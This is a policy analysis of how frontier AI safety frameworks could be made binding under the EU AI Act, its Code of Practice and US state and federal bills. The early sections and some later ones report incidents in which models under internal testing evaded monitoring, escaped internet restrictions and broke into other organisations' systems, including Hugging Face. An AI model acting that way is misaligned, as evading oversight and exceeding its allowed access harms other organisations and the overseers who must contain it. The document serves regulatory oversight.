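Models with public weights are an exception, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. For other models, Article 92 of the EU AI Act says the AI Office may itself evaluate them or appoint independent experts to do so if the information it has obtained is insufficient. Its American and British counterparts lack this power.

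Another weakness of voluntary access is that the public may never see the results. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports are correct, CAISI can still warn the government and the developer, but outsiders can't compare a company's safety claims with an official result.

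### The Hugging Face incident and models before release

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got around restrictions on their internet access, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later wrote that the incident had been very costly and had greatly delayed its model development. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and a similar report about a Meta model followed in August.

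These cases are difficult for any framework built around release, because the harm came from testing, before any customer had used the models. Requiring more tests would not have prevented the harm and could have increased the danger, because testers often work with reduced safeguards to find out what a model can do.

The EU Code does cover part of this period. Under the Code, evaluations are "integral along the entire model lifecycle", and a signatory must consider whether the risks of development and internal use are acceptable. But its duties reach the AI Office at different times:

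| Duty | Before release? | What officials would know about a model in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Yes | The company's general procedures |
| Light evaluations during development | Yes | Usually nothing until the Model Report |
| Assessment by outside evaluators | Must finish before release, but may start after internal use has begun | Usually nothing until the Model Report |
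| Model Report | Due by release, with a possible extension | Nothing |
| Report of a serious incident | Probably | What happened, after the event |
| California's summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

Larkfield, the invented company, gave the AI Office its Framework on 14 December and its Model Report on 22 March. For the 98 days in between, officials would have known how Larkfield generally manages risk, but would not have had a report on this model.

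Suppose the model had broken into another company's systems on 1 February. If Larkfield noticed that day, and the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, its first report would have been due by 6 February. If its monitoring missed the break-in for three weeks, the report would not have been due until 27 February, because the reporting period would have started only when Larkfield noticed. Such a delay is realistic, since some of the incidents at Anthropic initially went undetected, according to Charnock and colleagues.

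It is also unclear how the rules apply to a model that a developer never intends to sell. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a purely internal model. California's law covers internal use and requires developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risk, but the state would depend on the quality of whatever assessment the developer had made.

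The investigation at OpenAI shows that what outsiders can learn afterwards may be limited even when the developer cooperates. METR and Redwood Research worked on site for six days, asked how OpenAI had put together the data, and requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

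A framework could close much of this gap by imposing a duty that starts before risky internal testing. For instance, it could require a developer to show that an outside evaluator has tried to break out of the test environment before the developer runs a highly capable model there with reduced safeguards. The British guidance of 2023 had already suggested a similar step before training runs. Officials would have evidence about the company's containment before an incident without having to approve each test, a requirement that would slow research badly.

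## Making a framework binding in the European Union

A duty to secure dangerous tests before running them would bind developers only if the law contained it or let a public body impose it. The EU's AI Act and the Code both cover the most capable models. The Act is law, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaches it. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and departing from it is not in itself an offence.

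### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

Article 55 of the Act applies to every developer that puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
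- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks

Article 53 adds documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models as a whole. American and Chinese companies have the same duties as European ones because the Act covers developers "irrespective of whether those providers are established" in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

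Article 55 sets out four duties in a few lines, and the Code's 40 pages explain how to carry them out. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, and the Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Act's rules for labelling AI-generated content work in much the same way, with a separate voluntary code and binding duties, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

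Following the Code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would. A standard brings a presumption of conformity, so the regulator must treat the company as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless there is good reason to think otherwise. The Code brings no such presumption, so a company could in theory carry out every measure in it and still breach Article 55, though in practice the Commission would have to explain why a text it had called adequate was not enough.

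### Who signed

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Amazon, IBM and Cohere also signed in the summer of 2025. No leading Chinese developer had signed by then.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. He also argued that it would hold back the development and use of frontier AI in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on such models.

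The complaint about scope has some merit, because the Code contains duties that Article 55 does not mention. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker. Without the Code, Meta must still meet the four broad duties in Article 55, which are less certain than the Code's detailed measures, although it has more freedom to argue about what they mean. Publishing a model's weights would not remove these duties, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to models with systemic risk, according to Arab48.

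Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were very harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It is therefore in the same position as OpenAI or Anthropic on safety, but has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

### Three developers under the same law

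Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, has two competitors. Ashdown has also signed the Code but skips the outside evaluators because waiting for them would delay its launch by a month. Pellworth hasn't signed and uses only its own testers. All three have a model with systemic risk on the market and an annual turnover of €4 billion. In the spring of 2027, the AI Office asks each company how it tested its model.

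Larkfield sends the Office the outside evaluators' findings and refers to its Model Report. According to guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, supervision of a signatory will focus on whether it follows the Code, so Larkfield can expect fairly predictable questions. The Office can still investigate further if the tests look poor.

Ashdown can rely on the Code for everything except outside evaluation, where it has to show that its own tests satisfied Article 55. This could be awkward, because it accepted outside evaluators as the right method when it signed. But if its testers were skilled and thorough, it may not have broken the law. If Ashdown instead claims to have used outside evaluators, the Commission can fine it for the false answer, even if the tests were good.

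Pellworth has to justify its whole approach. The guidelines suggest that a company in its position compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

| | Larkfield | Ashdown | Pellworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Signs and complies | Signs and skips outside evaluators | Does not sign |
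| Must obey Article 55 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it shows compliance | Through the Code | Through the Code, with its own case for in-house testing | With its own case for every measure |
| Likely questions | Whether it kept to the Code | Why it departed from the Code | Broader and more frequent ones |
| Penalty for departing from the Code | None | None in itself | None |
| Highest fine for breaching Article 55 | €120 million | €120 million | €120 million |

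Ashdown and Pellworth have nearly the same legal problem with their testing, even though only one made a promise. The promise could still affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account. That would normally help a signatory, but it is less clear how it would affect one that broke the commitment.

It is unsettled whether the AI Act itself requires companies to use outside evaluators. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described using them as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it, and the Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". Her reading would make one of the Code's measures binding on companies that never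 signed the Code. Pellworth would have a good argument against that reading, at least until outside evaluation becomes so common that a company can hardly call its methods state of the art without it.

### Routes to a stronger text

Article 56(6) of the original Act let the Commission raise the Code's status by approving it and giving it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission would do this through an implementing act, a detailed measure adopted under an existing law, after a vote by a committee of national representatives.

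The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed that power by replacing Article 56(6) with effect from 27 July 2026. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states and used to share responsibility for the assessment.

Legislators explained that codes have limited legal effect and bring no presumption of conformity, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. They thus treated the Code's weak status as settled, although approval was one of the few ways to strengthen it. Losing that option may matter less than it seems, because EU data protection law also lets the Commission give codes of conduct general validity, and those codes remain voluntary. Approval might have meant only that developers could rely on the Code in every member state.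 The Act never made clear whether approval would also have bound Meta.

Several other routes remain.

| Route | Effect on developers | What has to happen first | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | The Commission requests a standard, and the European standards bodies write it | No request for the Article 55 duties is known |
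| Common specifications (Article 41) | Follow them, or justify an equivalent solution | A request for a standard fails or produces an unsuitable text | Not available without such a request |
| Common rules (Article 56(9)) | Probably binding on all developers | The AI Office finds the Code inadequate | Available in law, but the Code still counts as adequate |
| Approval with general validity | Unclear | | Removed in July 2026 |
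| Amendment of the Act | Binding | Parliament and the member states agree | No amendment to add risk tiers is known |

The Act treats a harmonised standard as the normal route. A standard would give companies that followed it more legal certainty than the Code does, but it would still be voluntary. Its quality would also depend on the standards bodies, where industry is heavily represented.

It would probably take years as well. The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because the standards for them were late. The rules for such software will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Experts know much more about testing recruitment software than about measuring whether a model could escape human control. The Omnibus orders a new request for standards, but the request does nothing for frontier models. It is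 meant only to help companies that must comply with both the high-risk rules and other product laws.

Common specifications are meant as a fallback, which the Commission writes itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable. A developer could still use another method, but would have to show that it was at least as good. This would be sensible for a frontier framework, because the company would bear the burden of proof and methods could still change. However, the Commission cannot use this option until it has requested a standard and failed to get a suitable one.

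The Commission's strongest remaining tool is its power to set common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55, which the Omnibus left unchanged. It could use this power to require minimum risk tiers from signatories and non-signatories alike. It would first have to find the Code inadequate after having praised it, which would be embarrassing and would unsettle companies that had organised their work around the text. Threatening to use the power may be more useful than using it, because signatories have a reason to accept a stricter revision of the Code if the alternative is a binding rule.

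### Limits set by the Court of Justice

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the standards bodies are private organisations. Several judgments of the EU's Court of Justice affect how far such texts can become legally binding.

The oldest case is *Meroni*, from 1958. The authority that ran the European coal and steel market had let private-law bodies manage a levy on scrap metal. When Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, the Court ruled that a public authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise, but not wide discretion to make policy. In 2014, the Court took a more permissive view of an EU financial agency's powers, but stressed that they were precisely limited and open to judicial review.

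The Code's expert drafters made many choices that look like policy, such as which four risks every signatory must assess and how well funded an attacker its security must withstand. This causes little difficulty while the Code is voluntary, because the drafters cannot compel anyone to follow it. A law requiring every developer to follow whatever they wrote would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. The Commission could reduce the problem by examining the draft, giving its own reasons and adopting the text as its own act.

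Even then, the Commission may not be able to make some decisions. EU legislators must settle the essential elements of a law themselves, and the Court held in a 2012 case on border surveillance at sea that these include rules that require political choices. A method for testing a model's cyber abilities is probably a technical detail, but a rule that developers may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people looks more like a political choice. A company would have a serious argument that only Parliament and the member states may make it.

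*James Elliott* (2016) was a dispute between a construction company and its supplier over crushed stone that the company blamed for cracks in a Dublin building. The Court held that the harmonised standard for such stone was part of EU law, although a private body had written it, and that the Court could therefore interpret it. The standard was part of EU law because it implemented a directive, the Commission had supervised its drafting, and it took legal effect through publication in the EU's Official Journal.

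If a harmonised standard replaced the Code, judges could give a final ruling on the meaning of a phrase such as "acceptable risk". The Code shares some features with such a standard, since the Act provides for it and the Commission organised its drafting and assessed the result. But it lacks the presumption of conformity, which was central to the Court's reasoning. A court would more likely interpret Article 55 itself and treat the Code as evidence of good practice.

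In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused because of copyright. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires. Anyone can already read the Code for free, but the judgment would matter if the Code's contents moved into a standard, because standards bodies usually sell their texts. They might be less willing to write a standard that they had to give away, but people outside the industry could check what it required.

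### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers followed on 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a date the Omnibus did not change. The extra time matters less at the frontier than elsewhere, because the leading companies replace their models often.

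The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

For a large company, delaying a launch could cost more than a fine. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, and a new model would bring in an extra €10 million a day. The highest possible fine is €600 million, which is what the developer would forgo in 60 days of delay. If it sees a one in four chance of that fine, the expected cost is €150 million, or 15 days of delay. A developer concerned only with profit might then release the model without finishing its safeguards if they needed another month. Losing access to the EU market would be a much stronger threat. But the Commission can demand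 specific mitigations for systemic risk only after its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers, including inspections of company premises in the EU and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers apply to AI systems the Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, and not directly to Article 55 duties for the underlying model. However, the Office can use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, so evidence from inspecting a chatbot might also help in a case about the model.

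The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

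The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, concludes that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code has become the standard for all companies, including those that refused to sign it. This would make supervision simpler and more consistent, but it would also give a text written by outside experts more force than the Act gives it. Meta's complaint about scope would be strongest in court on this last point.

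In October, Virkkunen said the companies that had received requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

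Virkkunen told reporters that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. Even so, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, and fines for late reports would not fix that.

In October, news reports such as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. In November, however, Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step, so the process had probably not gone beyond gathering information. The AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on enforcement on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No developer of these models is known to have been fined.

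### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

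Parts of the text support this. Article 55 covers risks that come from developing a model, and the exclusion for testing does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an escape is an accident. The exclusion also seems hard to reconcile with Stan's (2026) summary, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, which states that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission may be able to do this only for a model that a company is about to put on the market.

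If the Act starts to apply when the model escapes, as the official suggests, the Commission can demand an incident report and corrective measures. But it would struggle to punish the company for poor containment beforehand, because the Act did not yet apply. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that they must keep the risks of development and internal use acceptable. The voluntary Code goes further than the Act here, but the Commission can't fine a company for breaching the Code alone. A firm duty to contain a model before testing it would probably require an amendment to the Act.

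## Making a framework binding in the United States

The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but no US federal law requires a frontier developer to have a safety framework. NIST has no power to impose one, so its texts bind a company only when someone with legal power adopts them, usually through a contract, a state law or another agency's regulation.

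### How a NIST security standard became compulsory

The best example is SP 800-171, a list of security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as drawings of a missile part. The document is only guidance on its own, but the Defense Department made it compulsory by writing it into contracts.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 |
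| August 2015 | The department adds it to a contract clause, and later sets the end of 2017 as the deadline for compliance |
| November 2020 | Contractors must score themselves against the standard and file the score |
| December 2024 | The rule creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) takes effect |
| November 2025 | New contracts begin to require CMMC, mostly with self-assessment |
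| November 2026 | Scheduled start of certification by outside assessors for many contractors |

For years, nobody checked most of the scores that contractors gave themselves, and the department added outside assessors because those scores were unreliable. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 points on a scale from −203 to 110. The following year, a consultant it hired found that the true score was −142. The company left the old score on file until June 2023, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who deceive the government to get paid. A contract can therefore give a voluntary standard legal force.

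Updating the standard was also awkward. The contract clause originally referred to whichever version was in force when the department invited bids. In May 2024, just before NIST published a third revision, the department fixed the clause to the second revision, which CMMC also uses. This gave contractors a stable target, but assessors now certify them against a text from 2020.

The government could treat frontier AI the same way. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to build on existing schemes such as CMMC. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for federal law, recommends that, for sensitive uses, agencies stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models.

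Contracts would work well for protecting model weights, because an assessor can check whether a company encrypts its files. They are less suitable for limiting how dangerous a model can be. A developer can turn down government work, and a contract for a chatbot would not normally cover an unreleased model that the company tests on its own servers. An assessor would also need capability thresholds to check a model against, and NIST has written none.

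### Legal protection for companies that follow NIST

Some states reward companies for following NIST's documents. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's SP 800-171. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 lets a company that breaks its rules on harmful uses of AI escape liability if the company finds the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile. Colorado's 2024 AI Act also gave companies a defence based on NIST's main framework, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to consumers.

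These laws encourage but don't require companies to follow NIST's guidance. The reward is protection against lawsuits, so a company that doesn't expect to be sued gains little. The Texas law also refers to future versions of the guidance. If the White House tells NIST to delete a subject from the profile, a company in Texas could do less and keep its legal protection without any vote in the Texas legislature. Ohio's law has the same problem after a year's delay, while the Defense Department avoided it by specifying a fixed version of the text.

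### What the state frontier laws require

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks:

| Law | Main duties | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and comply with it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
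| New York, RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, with a yearly independent audit | The state |

None of the three lets an agency decide which capabilities are too dangerous. California requires a developer to describe how it has taken national and international standards into account. The developer must therefore at least mention NIST's work, but it may explain why it chose something else. New York comes closest because its new office can make rules for carrying out the law, but the developer still writes the framework and sets the thresholds.

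SB 813, a California bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would instead have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries. Each organisation would have proposed its own standard for judging safety, subject to the state's approval. The bill is not known to have become law, but the leading federal bill now has a similar design.

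### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. This is the closest a bipartisan American bill has come to a government framework.

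The duties grow with the size of the developer. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It must also publish a framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

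Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier's judgement matters more because the weakness of company policies lies in the thresholds companies set for themselves.

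The coverage rules have a gap because the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. If a company learned to build a model as dangerous as those covered with only 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. A developer that spent $3 billion a year on a model as capable as its rivals' would have an auditor but no verifier.

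#### Benefits against risks

The verifier assesses whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, safeguards meet this standard if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both.

This is the only general test of acceptable risk in the bill, and it sets no upper limit on risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 billion a year. The model would pass a simple version of the test if its benefits were worth $200 billion a year, but fail if they were worth $50 billion. The test therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. Economists often weigh costs and benefits this way, but aviation regulators do not accept a higher crash rate for an airliner because it is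 popular.

The Under Secretary could write stricter minimum requirements if the bill allows it, but the wording is unclear. The bill orders regulations on "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks", but it also describes a framework as containing the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer". Commerce could read the first phrase as permission to set a minimum threshold for help with biological weapons. A developer could reply that, under the second, officials may require it to have thresholds but may not choose them. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence that says whether Commerce may set the thresholds.

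#### What happens when a verifier finds a weakness

If a verifier tells a very large developer that its biological safeguards are too weak and recommends better filters, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion.

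The bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, missing a report or misleading officials, but not for leaving a weakness in place. The Under Secretary's regulations may specify when a developer must correct a problem, and publicity would create some pressure, but under the bill itself a company could honestly report that it disagreed and leave the problem uncorrected.

If the danger were "imminent", the verifier would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer could seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order,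 and could then go to court.

The bill's penalties for most violations reach $1 million a day. If releasing a model early were worth $10 million a day to a developer, it could pay the fine and keep $9 million a day. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, enough to cancel the gain, and a wilful violation would be a crime. The bill therefore deters violations much more strongly in an emergency than in the months before one, when a weak safeguard would be easier to fix.

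It would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the regulations would be due by 28 December 2027 and the frameworks by July 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier six months after issuing the regulations, the largest developers would have until late June 2029 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until December 2029. Leading developers now release several models a year, so they could release many more before that report.

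### Other federal plans

OpenAI's blueprint would build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, an approach the company calls reverse federalism. Congress would adopt the requirements those laws share for the whole country and make CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, a permanent institution. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend safeguards. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

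*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government much more control. A federal regulator would set binding standards for each developer's framework in five areas, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The developer would supply expertise but would not have the final word. The standards could become stricter as methods improved, and the technical details could change, but the public's margin of safety could not shrink from one review to the next.

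| Question | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the content? | Commerce sets minimum requirements, and the developer writes the rest | Congress sets general duties, and the developer writes the framework | The regulator sets binding standards for what the framework must achieve |
| Who checks? | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest firms | A yearly auditor, CAISI and assessors it certifies | Government examiners, joined later by accredited private ones |
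| Who can stop a release? | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | Only the developer | Senior officials for 72 hours, then longer if they apply to a court |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Enforceable consequences, with no amounts | Penalties set by statute, with no amounts |
| Effect on state law | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas | Overrides state laws on the same risks | Leaves states free to demand more |

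OpenAI's plan places the fewest requirements on a developer at release. The company argues that a new institution should build skill and credibility before it takes on more duties, which is reasonable given CAISI's small budget. But under the plan, a developer could release a model because the government lacked the staff to evaluate it in time. It might be fairer to give the government a short extension or require the developer to pay for more evaluators.

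ARI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors disagree most sharply about private verifiers. ARI thinks there is no healthy market for them yet, so government examiners should do all the verification at first. Private verifiers could later check whether a company follows its framework, but only officials would judge whether the framework is adequate. ARI's model is the Federal Reserve, which assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would judge both compliance and adequacy for the biggest firms.

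The two plans also treat a negligent verifier differently. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would accept a job in which one mistake could bankrupt them. ARI would allow limited protection only while government examiners were checking the same area, and would withdraw it once the public depended on the private verifier. ARI would also collect developers' fees in a public fund, cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer, and rotate the examiners.

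ARI's plan depends on the government hiring people who could earn far more at the companies they examine. If Congress passed the standards but not the budget, the examiners would struggle to keep up. ARI expects the work to outgrow the government's capacity eventually, so its plan allows for private verifiers. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Anthropic has moved towards the stricter proposals since its leaked draft bill, and now opposes broad preemption. In November, Dario Amodei also requested a broader power to block models than the one in the FRONTIER Act, which is limited to imminent danger.

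#### A bill about shutting systems down

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is narrower. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and companies that disobeyed an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

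Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, but the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

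### Precise about state law, vague about measurement

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt, or override, some state laws on AI. States could place no "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office cites the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind this provision addresses. The bill would preserve rules for people who use AI, laws protecting minors and states' own purchasing rules.

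The bill is much less precise about how to measure danger. Organisations applying for a verifier's licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether these were adequate. Two verifiers could use different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment and revoke licences, which would help, but the bill does not require verifiers to use a common test.

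This order of priorities is risky for the public. Courts could fairly easily apply the clause removing states' powers, but the federal protection replacing them would depend on regulations, licences and tests that do not yet exist. If the preemption clause took effect at once, some developers could be free of the state requirement for up to a year before the federal one began. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal rules were working.

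Some vagueness is sensible, because tests of frontier models go out of date quickly. But Congress could fund CAISI to develop tests and require every verifier to use them alongside its own tests. A June draft of the bill would have established CAISI in law, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but the July version gives the main powers to the new Under Secretary.

#### Ceiling or floor

The technology industry wants a single national rule that states may not exceed. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte also presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The industry group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion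 of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions.

The case for uniform rules is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. Only a few very rich companies have to comply, and the three state laws have much in common, as OpenAI itself stresses. A company can probably submit the same framework in California, New York and Illinois. Compliance would cost more if states set conflicting thresholds or required separate tests.

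Many state politicians object to a federal ceiling on state AI rules. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen some state AI laws for three years. They warned that companies would use the freeze to get state protections struck down in court. Members of both parties object to preemption. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the earlier draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

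On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum instead. It would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. This would remove the risk of replacing a working state law with an unfinished federal system.

Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective, which may not be obvious. Suppose a state requires a report within 24 hours but only if someone dies, while the federal law allows 72 hours but also covers stolen weights. ARI would compare the two laws duty by duty. Following the federal rule would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. The company would therefore have to meet both the state's 24-hour deadline for deaths and the federal requirements.

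### Voluntary agreements and the administration's case

The Trump administration has preferred making agreements with companies to regulating them through legislation. In June 2026, the president signed the executive order Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It asks some AI companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

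The administration argues that American companies must be free to innovate for the country to stay ahead, and that 50 sets of state rules would hold them back, especially small ones. In March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The government can also set up voluntary agreements quickly and change what it asks for as soon as models improve. The accord needed only a signing ceremony, while CMMC took years to draft.

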